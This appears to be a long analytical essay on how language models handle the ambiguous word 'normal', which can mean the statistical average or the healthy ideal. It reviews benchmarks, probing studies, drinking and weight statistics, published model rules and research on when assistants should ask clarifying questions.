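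The benchmark has no measured rates to compare the predictions with, so a model could score well by exaggerating discrimination. The questions also state which sense the researchers want, so they test whether a model can follow that instruction. This is necessary for choosing the right sense when none is stated, but it is much easier.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing a question that leaves the intended sense unstated. Using a simplified prompt and 20 scenarios for each kind of decision, the researchers asked what outcome each person was most likely to get "in the real world", then removed the word "likely". GPT-OSS 120B's score fell from 0.51 to 0.06. The "should" questions hadn't changed, so its share of equal predictions must have risen by 45 percentage points. Bhargava and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards the normative sense. But without "likely", the question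 could also seem to ask for a definite outcome, and identical qualifications give no reason to predict different outcomes for two people.

Removing the word "likely" had as large an effect as many differences between models. It moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first place to third and Mistral Large 3 from third to first. Removing "should" changed every model's average score by less than 0.03, because the prompt still described the model as the sole decision maker.

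Islam and Erana found similar effects of wording in the story task. The small model GPT-5 nano scored 0.74 with a plain prompt, 0.67 with a prompt that set out reasoning steps and 0.80 with a prompt that showed both senses side by side. A test of "normal" therefore needs several paraphrases of every question. A gap between "normal" and "average" is convincing only if it is larger than the gaps between paraphrases that use the same word. Showing both senses side by side would spoil a test of which sense the model picks by default, because it reveals that there is a choice.

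The order of options also affects which one a model picks. When Bhargava and colleagues made six models choose one person, all six favoured whoever was listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had seemed to favour the privileged candidates in hiring because the prompt always listed them first. If a test offers the average and the recommended figure as options, half the prompts should list the average first and the other half should list the recommended figure first.

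The model judge worked well, though it only had to pick which of two people got the better outcome. Its labels matched a human checker's 98.8% of the time and those of a model from another company 99.2% of the time, but the human checker was one of the researchers.

### Looking for ambiguity inside the model

Asking a model the same question many times may not reveal whether it treats the question as ambiguous. Varied answers would suggest several readings, but a steady answer may mean only that the model has settled on one. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that on 50.3% to 73.0% of underspecified programming tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, ten attempts all produced programs that behaved alike. Jang and colleagues found that tuned models also tend to repeat one answer even when told to vary it.

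Another test compares the probabilities a model gives to different texts. *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024) uses DUST, a collection of 2,123 underspecified sentences, each paired with a clearer version, such as "Don't spend too much" and "Don't spend too much cash". It tests whether a model gives a higher probability to a text that labels the two sentences correctly than to one that swaps the labels. Mistral 7B did so 74% of the time and the older GPT-2 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

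The models did worse when nothing in the text mentioned underspecification. After "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", a model should give about equal probability to a continuation in which Danny has the telescope and one in which Andrei does. After a clearer sentence, it should give one continuation a much higher probability. None of the models showed a significantly larger difference after the clearer sentences. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful.

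Wildenburg and colleagues left out words with several meanings because sentences that contain them are hard to make clearer with a small change. "Normal" is an exception, since a tester can replace it with "average" or "healthy". The tester could then compare the probabilities the model assigns to "most men weigh about that much" and "doctors recommend that weight" after each version. This would also work on base models, which don't answer questions reliably, so it could show whether tuning changes the default reading. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't provide.

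Researchers have also looked for ambiguity in models' internal representations. *Trick or Neat* (2025) reports that asking models directly did not reliably identify ambiguous sentences, but that simple classifiers trained on these representations could, sometimes with more than 90% accuracy. A model may therefore carry information about an ambiguity it fails to mention, though this doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers.

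*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (Regneri, Scheller and Laue, September 2026) examined where in a model the meaning of an ambiguous word is settled. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on recipes or children's stories in which they had replaced both words of a pair with a single invented word. "Structalade" stood for the unrelated words "structure" and "marmalade", and "papango" for the similar words "papaya" and "mango". When a sentence also contained one of the original words, the model's activity for words like "structalade" moved towards that word's meaning in the middle layers, but it hardly moved for words like "papango".

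A clear context might move "normal", as it moved "structalade", if the model has two separate senses of the word, but might leave it in place, like "papango", if the model has a single blended notion. But the lack of movement for "papango" is hard to interpret because papaya and mango are so similar that it had little distance to move. The average and the ideal are also similar for many quantities, so an experiment with "normal" would have the same problem unless it used cases where they are far apart.

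## Arguments over which sense should be the default

Tests can show which sense of "normal" a model uses by default, but not which it should use. Four possible policies lead to quite different answers to a question such as "What is a normal amount to drink at my age?" A model could report what is common unless the user asks for advice. It could use the word as ordinary speakers do, even if they blend the average and the ideal. It could recommend an amount whenever the common amount is harmful. Or it could have no fixed default and work out the sense each time. Nobody seems to have defended any of these policies at length in print, but developers' rules for their models and research on normality supply many of the arguments.

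### What Americans drink and what health authorities advise

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 54% of American adults said they drink alcohol. These drinkers reported averaging 2.8 drinks in the past week, and 40% had gone more than a week without one. The mean across all adults was therefore about 1.5 drinks, but the median and mode were both zero because about two thirds of adults had drunk nothing that week.

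Sales figures suggest a much higher average. In the early 2020s, Americans bought about 2.5 gallons of pure alcohol a year for each person aged 14 and over. A standard American drink contains 0.6 fluid ounces of alcohol, so this comes to about 10 drinks a week. People tend to report less than they drink, and surveys miss many of the heaviest drinkers. The economist Philip Cook scaled up survey answers from 2001–2002 to match sales and estimated that the top tenth of adults averaged about 74 drinks a week, while more than half had less than one.

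Health authorities disagree too. The American dietary guidelines for 2020–2025 set a limit of two drinks a day for men and one for women. The next edition, from January 2026, replaced these numbers with advice to drink less. Britain's chief medical officers advise no more than 14 units a week, which is about eight American drinks. Canadian guidance from 2023 puts the limit for low risk at two drinks a week, and the World Health Organization said the same year that no amount is safe.

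| Figure | Drinks per week |
|---|---|
| Median American adult, from the survey | 0 |
| Mean American adult, from the survey | About 1.5 |
| Mean American aged 14 and over, from sales | About 10 |
| Canadian limit for low risk | 2 |
| British limit | About 8 |
| American limit for women, 2020–2025 | 7 |
| American limit for men, 2020–2025 | 14 |

The limits are maximums rather than ideals, and no authority tells people who don't drink to start. They can also depend on age, which the user mentions without giving a number. Most Americans under 21 can't legally buy alcohol, and the US National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism has advised healthy people over 65 to have no more than seven drinks a week.

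### Reporting what is common

The main argument for a descriptive default is that people can't easily detect a recommendation that looks like a fact. Suppose a 45-year-old American woman asks how many drinks a week is normal, and the model, using the older American limit, answers up to seven. She will probably take this as a statement about other women, most of whom drink far less, and have no reason to ask anything else. If she had wanted advice and the model had told her what most women drink, she could have seen that this was a statistic and asked how much is safe.

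But listeners may also take a statistic as approval. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, quotes Hacking's remark that the word "normal" keeps "whispering in your ear that what is normal is also all right". If a model tells a man who has ten drinks a week that ten is normal, because that is the average from sales, he may conclude that his drinking is safe, even though it is above both the British and the Canadian limits.

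A defender can reply that the model should say "average" instead of "normal". This would help if the approval comes from the word "normal", but less so if people tend to accept whatever they believe is common.

### From common to acceptable

Bear and Knobe think that people do tend to accept what is common. They warned about this in an opinion article, published in The New York Times as *The Normalization Trap* and in Gulf News as *Caught in the normalisation trap*. They argue that because the everyday notion of the normal mixes the typical with the good, behaviour that becomes more common also comes to seem more normal, and therefore less bad. Their main example is Donald Trump's conduct as president, which they expected to cause less outrage the more often it happened. They say the same of any controversial practice that spreads, whether or not it deserves its bad reputation. They think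 people can keep the typical and the good apart, but that this takes discipline and most people seldom do it.

Bear and Knobe's own studies support only the first half of this argument. They show that the average affects what people call normal, but not that people condemn something less once they call it normal.

In *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017) told children aged 4 to 13 and adults about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who did harmless things differently, such as eating different kinds of berries. They then asked the participants to judge a Hibble who ate the Glerks' berries. Children disapproved, though older children disapproved less. Nobody had told them that Hibbles ought to eat a particular berry, so they had inferred a rule from what Hibbles usually ate.

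Inferring what people should do from what they usually do can be a sensible way to learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes how children learn much of what their community requires without deliberate teaching. It also reports that many theorists think people are biased towards doing what most others do. A child who sees everyone take off their shoes at the door has good evidence of a rule.

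The experiment with the Hibbles concerned harmless behaviour, so it can't show whether people excuse harmful behaviour once it is common. Lindström and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in nine experiments. Participants judged other people's selfish and generous choices as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when those choices were common than when they were rare.

These findings seem to count against a descriptive default, since a model that tells millions of people how common a bad habit is might make the habit more acceptable. But people often overestimate how common such habits are, as Bear and Knobe's participants did with television viewing and students tend to do with other students' drinking. In such cases an accurate figure makes the habit look rarer, and so perhaps less acceptable. The benefit may be small, however, since a 2015 Cochrane review of programmes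 that told students how much their peers drink found effects too small to matter much.

Telling people an accurate average can also lead those who are doing better than average to do worse. In a 2007 experiment, Schultz and colleagues told 290 Californian households how their electricity use compared with the neighbourhood average. Heavy users cut back, but light users started to use more. The increase disappeared when the message to light users also included a smiling face to show approval.

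The result with the smiling face suggests that a model should give a separate judgement of whether the amount is good alongside an average, but it doesn't support replacing the average with a recommendation that looks like an average. If a model tells a light drinker that up to 14 drinks a week is normal, it makes heavy drinking seem more common than it is, which is the effect Bear and Knobe worry about.

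### Meaning what speakers mean

Someone who favours ordinary usage can argue that the descriptive default gets English wrong. If speakers use "normal" for something between the average and the ideal, then three hours is the right answer to a question about a normal amount of television. A model that gives the average instead is using "normal" as a technical term without saying so. Listeners will still take the word in its ordinary sense, so if they are told that ten drinks a week is normal, they will assume that ten is at least fairly acceptable, even though the model was reporting only an average.

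A blended number is nearly useless as an answer to the drinking question, though. The midpoint between the sales average of ten drinks a week and the Canadian limit of two is six, which is neither what the average American drinks nor what Canadian authorities advise. The user can't work out either figure from six alone, because it is also the midpoint between twelve and zero.

A blend also depends on an ideal, and the model's ideal may differ from the user's. When a friend says six drinks a week is about normal, the listener knows the friend and can allow for the friend's views on drinking. GPT-4 gave an ideal of zero for many habits where people's own ideals were higher, and a user who sees only the final number can't allow for that.

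The argument from usage is stronger for yes-or-no questions. Someone who asks "Is it normal to have a glass of wine with dinner on Saturdays?" may want a single judgement of whether the habit is odd or worrying. "Yes" is a good answer because the habit is fairly common and within most drinking limits. The policy gives no easy answer when a habit is common but harmful, or rare but harmless. It also assumes that people share a blended notion, for which the evidence is mixed.

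### Advice where the average does harm

Someone who asks how "accommodate" is normally spelled wants the correct spelling, even if most people get it wrong. Kabbach uses spelling to argue that the goal for chatbots is correct and exceptional behaviour rather than normal human behaviour, because users have little use for a machine that makes ordinary mistakes. If "normal" can mean "correct" in a question about spelling, it can perhaps mean "healthy" in one about health.

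Teenagers' sleep is a more persuasive example for this argument than drinking. Health authorities recommend at least eight hours for teenagers, and about three quarters of American high-school students get less on school nights. If a tired 16-year-old asks whether six and a half hours is normal and a model says yes, the answer is defensible as a description, but it may stop them from doing anything about their tiredness.

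The argument is really about the costs of two mistakes. Let p be the probability that the user wants to know what is common. Let A be the harm of giving the average to someone who wanted advice, and B the harm of giving advice to someone who wanted the average. If the model can give only one figure, advice is the better choice when:

(1 − p) × A > p × B

If p is 0.8, A must be more than four times B. That is plausible for the tired teenager, who might go without help for months, but much less plausible for someone who asks how many books people normally read in a year.

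Applying this rule requires identifying when the average is harmful, which can be difficult. Average alcohol consumption is above the British limit when calculated from sales but below it when calculated from the survey, and the median is zero. Sleep isn't a clear case either, since about two thirds of American adults report getting the recommended seven hours or more. A model that treats most people's behavior as bad could correct a problem that the typical person doesn't have.

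Users may also lose trust in the model. If they learn that its "normal" figures for drinking are really health limits, they have reason to doubt its figures for income or commuting time. A defender of the normative default can accept this and say that the model should present its advice as advice. But the policy then settles only what a model should add when a common habit is dangerous, not what "normal" should mean, and someone who prefers a descriptive default could agree to that.

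### Whose average and whose ideal

Even a plain description requires choosing a population. "At my age" rules out some comparisons, but it leaves open whether the model should compare the user with other Americans, other women, other drinkers or her friends. Kabbach similarly argues that the "average" judge in the Turing test, where people try to tell a machine from a person, stands for a particular culture and period and is unlikely to represent humanity.

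If a model's answer doesn't specify a population, it will probably describe one that is prominent in the model's training text. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that models amplify the dominant patterns in that text and lose the rest, and that later training narrows them further towards what developers consider safe and desirable. Rios-Sialer takes the word "normativity" from queer theory, where it refers to the pressure that makes the usual path feel like the natural one. On this view, even a purely statistical answer can put pressure on people by making other ways of living harder to see.

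Rios-Sialer, for example, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. When the opening didn't give the nurse's sex, the model usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. This evidence comes from one prompt and an old model. Most nurses are women, so the usual story is a defensible picture of the most common case. But when the opening mentioned a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes twisted the story to make the nurse a woman, which is harder to defend.

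Rios-Sialer proposes that the people concerned specify which differences matter and how to measure them. A company testing a model could arrange this before release. It is less practical for someone who types one question about drinking and expects an answer in a few seconds.

It is equally unclear which ideal a model should use. A Muslim student in Britain may have a personal ideal of not drinking at all, while living among people who drink and under official advice that sets a limit of 14 units a week. An answer could reasonably start from the average for British students, the official limit or the student's own standard. People also disagree about the norms of their own country, so knowing where a user lives isn't enough to know what the user thinks is right.

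Local norms can also change faster than a model's training text. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn a group's norms by watching it. They put a newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, into a debate with two other models that followed a hidden rule, such as always including a certain word. The two models shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if it followed the rule too. A newcomer with only a memory of earlier debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when the researchers used a much stronger model. Adding a component designed to work out norms helped, though the results varied a lot from rule to rule.

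The researchers then gave the group some pointless habits that no one enforced. The newcomer copied these along with the real rule, and kept copying them even when penalized for it. Like the children who thought Hibbles should eat Hibble berries, it treated common behavior as required. Wynn and colleagues point out that children are more selective, since they copy pointless actions less when they have another explanation for them. The rules in the experiment were invented arbitrarily, so the results don't show how well a model knows a real community's drinking norms. They do suggest that a model may struggle to learn from a conversation which habits a group cares about.

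### Inferring the sense each time

The other policies fix in advance which sense applies, although people usually work this out from context. Any single default would fail at least one of these three people if they asked what a normal amount to drink is. A bar owner planning how much to stock needs sales figures. A 70-year-old who has just started taking blood pressure tablets needs advice that takes them into account. A student who feels left out because "everyone here drinks every night" may be most helped by learning that many students drink less than it seems.

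A model that infers the intended sense from context still needs a starting point. If the user gives no other clue, the answer depends largely on the model's prior, meaning how probable each sense was before the question, so the prior acts as a default. Inference also makes a model less predictable. Two people could type the same question and, without knowing why, get different figures because one of them mentioned a hangover last month and it was still in the model's memory.

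A supporter can answer that the prior should come from evidence about what users want, not from a principle about what "normal" ought to mean. This is a good reply, but nobody has published that evidence. A model that is still unsure can give both figures or ask the user, which makes the choice of default less important.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that favour inferring what people mean. These rules apply to any request whose meaning is open, so they cover the word "normal" even if they don't mention it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version of the company's rules, says that models must go beyond specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the rules on using conversations, memories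 and other context to understand what people intend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new rules that warns against two opposite errors. It criticises both a model that "follows instructions only literally" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For the drinking question, a model would make the first error if it gave only the median of zero to someone who obviously drinks. It would make the second if it decided that the user was worried about their health and presented a limit as the normal amount. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI wants its models to cover all the possibilities of an ambiguous question where they can.

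Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, set out in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), are similar. Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", look for the most plausible meaning and ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It should also care about users' long-term wellbeing, but should not lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance. A lecture on alcohol would break this rule, but one sentence telling a user that ten drinks a week is above the British limit probably wouldn't, and leaving it out could mean failing to care about the user's wellbeing.

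These rules describe what the companies aim for, and both companies admit that their models may fall short. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

OpenAI tells models to use context, so its rules are also least helpful when a user provides very little, for example by asking only about a normal amount to drink. The default matters most in these cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the rules have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example about a "normal" amount, with no sign of whether the user wants a comparison or advice, would better show what OpenAI wants.

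## Naming the sense, giving both answers or asking the user

A model that can't tell which sense of "normal" a user means doesn't have to guess. If someone asks "What does a normal American man of 5 feet 9 inches weigh?", it can reasonably reply in at least four ways.

| Response | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Answer in the likelier sense | "About 199 pounds." |
| Answer and name the sense | "About 199 pounds, if you mean the average." |
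| Give both figures | "The average is about 199 pounds, but the healthy range for that height is about 125 to 169." |
| Ask | "Do you want to know what men of that height weigh on average, or what weight is healthy?" |

Giving only the average weight is the riskiest reply, because a man of 195 pounds who is wondering whether to lose weight would take it as good news. Adding "if you mean the average" makes clear that the figure isn't advice. Giving both the average and a healthy weight answers him fully, but makes the reply longer for someone who only wanted the average. Asking which one the user means delays the answer for everyone.

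### The expected cost of each reply

The best reply depends on how likely each sense is and how much a mistake or a delay would inconvenience the user. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the user wants the average, and that a wrong reading causes the user 10 units of inconvenience, having to answer a question causes 2 and reading a second figure causes 1. If the model gives only the average, the expected inconvenience is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units. Asking which sense the user means causes 2 units, if the reply settles the matter, and giving both figures causes 1.

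Giving both answers takes little effort here because the user can read the second figure in a moment. If the user wants a long report on a normal diet, or a picture of a normal family, a second version might take 5 units of effort, while asking takes 2, so asking is better.

Naming the sense adds almost no effort for the user when the model has guessed right. The model guesses wrong 30% of the time. The user can then write back, which takes 2 units of effort, and read a second answer, which takes 1 unit if it is short and 5 if it is long. The expected extra effort is therefore 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units for a short answer and 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 units for a long one.

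| Response | Short answer | Long report or picture |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the likelier sense | 3 | 3 |
| Answer and name the sense | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Give both | 1 | 5 |
| Ask | 2 | 2 |

The loss from naming the sense in a short answer is 0.9 only if every user who gets the wrong sense notices. If only half of them notice, it rises to 1.95. Giving both answers has a lower loss unless more than about 95% notice.

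All these penalties are invented, and other values would change the ranking. If someone is idly curious about how many books people normally read, misreading the question might carry a penalty of only 1. Answering at once would then have an expected penalty of 0.3, and no other reply would have a lower one.

Asking is better than answering outright when the probability of a wrong reading, multiplied by the penalty for it, is greater than the penalty for asking. If a wrong reading loses 10 points and a question loses 2, a model should ask when it is less than 80% sure. Researchers have chosen very different penalties. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer and took away 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for each question. A wrong answer therefore scored 2 points less than a right one, which is 20 times the penalty for a question,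 so a model should ask unless it is 95% sure.

The basic model in *When to Ask a Question* (2026) assumes that asking one question is as bad as guessing one preference wrong. Under that assumption, asking which of two senses a user means could be worthwhile only if the answer also helped the AI model guess the user's other preferences, because a coin toss would get the sense wrong only half the time. Nobody seems to have measured how much a question about the sense of "normal" burdens real users.

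In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a general procedure. The model estimates how probable each possible intention is and simulates the user's likely answers to a question. It then calculates how much those answers would improve its final choice on average, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In the weight example, a question removes an expected loss of 3 and carries a penalty of 2, for a net gain of 1 over answering outright. Dong and colleagues tested the procedure on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But these tasks required a single final choice, such as one flight, so the results provide little evidence about replies that give two figures.

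### Letting the user correct the answer

In many conversations the user can object to a wrong answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for this with REVOIR, a method that compares asking first with answering and waiting for a correction. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user could correct answers, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no benefit. In a comparison using a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when the user could correct answers.

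REVOIR also did well on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where the user couldn't correct the result afterwards. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

These results support answering first and naming the sense when the user can easily correct the answer. But they come from simulating a user who knows what they want and objects whenever an answer misses it. A real user who reads "About 199 pounds" may not realise the figure is an average, and so has no reason to object.

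People overlook more obvious mistakes than an answer that uses the wrong sense of a word. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 21 people each checked three AI responses. Only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the source, and six noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement.

Their main experiment suggests that asking has a hidden drawback too. An AI assistant helped 180 people with decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment, and half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw one sound response and two that each broke a requirement. The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. But they spent less time checking the responses, wrote fewer follow-up requests and more often accepted a response unchanged, even when it contained an error. They were especially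 likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

By analogy, if a model asks a man what he means by "normal" weight and he says the average, he may be less inclined to doubt an average that is 20 pounds too low.

### How often models ask

Research on clarifying questions has used factual questions, shopping requests and database queries, not requests containing "normal" or "typical", so its results apply to those words only by analogy.

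Anthropic's rules tell Claude to ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but models seldom ask unless told to. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but when given the same kind of question to answer, they overwhelmingly answer it directly.

A model told to ask questions can ask too many. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who had a fixed list of preferences. The user corrected wrong assumptions, answered relevant questions and, when a question was irrelevant, told the model to use its best judgement. The table shows the results for ambiguous factual questions.

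| Measure | No instruction | Told to ask | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions per conversation | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions per conversation | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant questions per conversation (early ones count for less) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
| Correct final answers | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |

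For every two conversations, the instruction to ask avoided about one wrong assumption but added more than three repeated questions. Under the penalties assumed for the weight example, a wrong assumption counts as 10 and three repeated questions count as 6. The irrelevant questions would cancel much of the remaining benefit.

The researchers tuned the prompt with an automated tool that searched 600 conversations for recurring mistakes and revised the instructions. The tuned prompt gave the highest share of faultless conversations on all three of their benchmarks, but the 600 conversations came from those same benchmarks, so it may work less well elsewhere. Every request in the tests was also ambiguous, so the results don't show how often the model would ask about a clear one.

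Khebour and Krishnaswamy included clear requests as well as ambiguous ones in their test, in which a shopping assistant had to work out which item a customer meant. Without further training, a small Qwen model asked something in 51.9% of the cases that needed no question and asked nothing in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It would have scored higher if it had never asked anything. Most of its questions were offers, such as adding an item to the cart, and hardly any were about which item the customer meant.

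### Training models to ask useful questions

Preference tuning may help explain why models seldom ask clarifying questions. Raters usually judge one reply at a time, and a question looks incomplete to them next to an answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, therefore judged a question by the answers it led to. Simulated users with different intentions replied to the question, the model answered each one, and the researchers counted how many users got the answer they wanted.

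Suppose ten users ask about a normal man's weight, and seven want the average while three want a healthy weight. A direct answer of 199 pounds, the average, satisfies seven. A good clarifying question lets the model satisfy all ten, so training favours the question. If both replies satisfy the same number of users, training favours the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

This tie-break does little to discourage asking. If nine of the ten users wanted the average, asking would still beat answering directly by ten to nine. Under the penalties assumed earlier, answering directly would be better, with a penalty of 1 against 2 for asking.

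The new scoring improved the model's clarifying questions. On a 100-point measure of how well the answers matched what users wanted, a small Llama 2 model scored 21.1 when it always answered without asking. When it always asked first, it scored 28.3 after learning from an ordinary reward model and 32.8 after learning from the new scores. A version that could choose whether to ask did so 56% of the time and scored 24.3, but its choices agreed with human labels of which user questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

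Asking also raised the score on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. Hints could also explain the gain, because GPT-4 simulated the user and was given the right answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but less obvious hints could have remained.

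*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and Gerstenberg, 2024) trained a model to ask questions that reveal a user's preferences. The model questioned a second model, which played a person with hidden preferences. A third model, which could see those preferences, wrote a good response to the person's request. Training favoured questions that made the questioner more likely to produce that response. After two rounds of training, the questioner's responses beat those of the original model on 72% of tasks. This result compares only the final responses and doesn't show whether each question was worth the user's time.

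For "normal", such training might favour asking what the user needs the figure for. That could reveal more than asking them to choose between two senses, since someone planning seats or a diet can explain their purpose without thinking about what the word means.

Later studies disagree about which kind of training works best. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), reinforcement learning raised a model's score on a writing task from 0.50 to 0.65, while imitating example conversations lowered it to 0.46. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards a model for both the timing and the content of its questions, and reports that more tasks succeeded, with shorter dialogues.

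Khebour and Krishnaswamy found that imitation worked almost perfectly. After learning from an ideal questioner, their model asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and two standard kinds of reinforcement learning did not improve it further. But the model's input listed the items the customer might mean, with only one entry whenever no question was needed. That list showed when to ask, and a request about a normal weight doesn't come with one.

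Reinforcement learning can also teach a model a fixed routine of questions. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model to find out how people like to have problems explained, for example with humour or with formal definitions. The model asked five questions and received a reward only for the final response, which made it hard to learn which questions had helped. On competition mathematics problems, it asked every user the same questions. On the other three sets of problems, different answers led to different next questions only 21% to 28% of the time.

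In one medical example, the model asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. On three of the four sets, the model did worse than a program that asked nothing and assumed everyone had average preferences, though the difference was small on one of them.

The researchers' own method first learns which preferences tend to go together, then chooses the question that would reveal the most about the user. If a user rejects a chatty tone, it asks about formal definitions next. Different answers changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time. Its responses achieved 80.8% of the possible improvement over a generic response, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning. The users were simulated, and the questions were about style, not the meaning of words.

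Many people who ask what is normal could usefully be asked, "Do you mean average or recommended?" But the same question would annoy an engineer who has already explained that the figure is for calculating the load on aircraft seats.

### Requests for simple language

People who ask for a simple explanation may be less likely to learn that a word has a second sense. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh, 2025) tested how five models define English nouns with several meanings. It counted a response as complete if the model gave every meaning, mentioned that there were others or asked for the context.

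| Request | Complete definitions (lowest and highest model) |
|---|---|
| A definition | 69% to 84% |
| A definition in simple language | 22% to 44% |
| An explanation for a five-year-old | 1% to 16% |

When asked to define "bat", for example, GPT-4o mini gave both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, but when asked for a definition in simple language, it gave only the animal.

One of the two remedies the researchers tried was a reminder in the prompt that some words have more than one meaning. With it, 30% to 59% of the explanations for a five-year-old were complete. But the reminder lowered GPT-4o mini's score on ordinary definitions from 80% to 64%.

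The other remedy was to fine-tune a small Llama model on 116 pairs of definitions, one more complete than the other. On words outside the training set, the share of complete answers rose from 50% to 76% for definitions in simple language, and from 5% to 19% for explanations aimed at a five-year-old.

Ellinger and colleagues didn't try either remedy on words with only one meaning, where it might add pointless caveats. The same could happen in a question about rainfall, where "normal" has only one sensible reading. Their results also may not carry over to "normal" because they tested nouns whose meanings are mostly further apart than the average and the ideal. If the results do carry over, someone who asks for a simple answer about weight is more likely to get a bare "199 pounds". Adding "on average" would make the sense clear without making the answer much harder to read.

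### Getting the average right

Naming the sense helps little if the figure is wrong, and prompting does not reliably correct it. The probabilities that *Verbalized Sampling* asks for may be wrong. Sivaprasad and colleagues added corrections to a request for a number illustrative of a distribution, but GPT-4 still leaned towards the ideal. Among the requests on which remedies have been tested, theirs is the closest to asking what is "normal" or "typical".

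Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han trained four small models on individual people's answers to three large social surveys. Each prompt described a group of people, gave a survey question and listed the possible answers.

They measured variety by the probability that two independent answers match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible answers. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, two people's answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model says yes 95% of the time, two of its answers match with probability 0.905. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives 1.74, and a ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike.

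Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move the ratio further from 1. For the model that had started closest to 1, it rose to 2.2 on one survey before coming back down.

A ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the answers are right. A model that says yes 40% of the time, when 60% of people do, also has a matching probability of 0.52. The researchers prove that the two matching probabilities must be close if the model's distribution is close to the human one:

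|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

C is the matching probability, p is the human distribution, q is the model's distribution, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from p. The reverse doesn't follow, so anyone using this method to improve answers about a normal amount would have to check the average as well as the variety.

Fine-tuning on survey answers would also teach a model the survey's errors, such as people's tendency to report less than they drink.

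Looking up the statistics before answering is a more direct way to get a current average, but no published study appears to have tested whether it improves answers about what is normal or typical. The nearest evidence is cautionary, since Su and Cardie found that giving models retrieved text made them even less likely to ask a clarifying question.

A model can also end up using one sense by accident because of what its search returns. A search for "normal weight", for example, will probably return the official healthy range and not the average. The model could avoid this by searching separately for average weight and healthy weight, which would also give it both figures for its reply.
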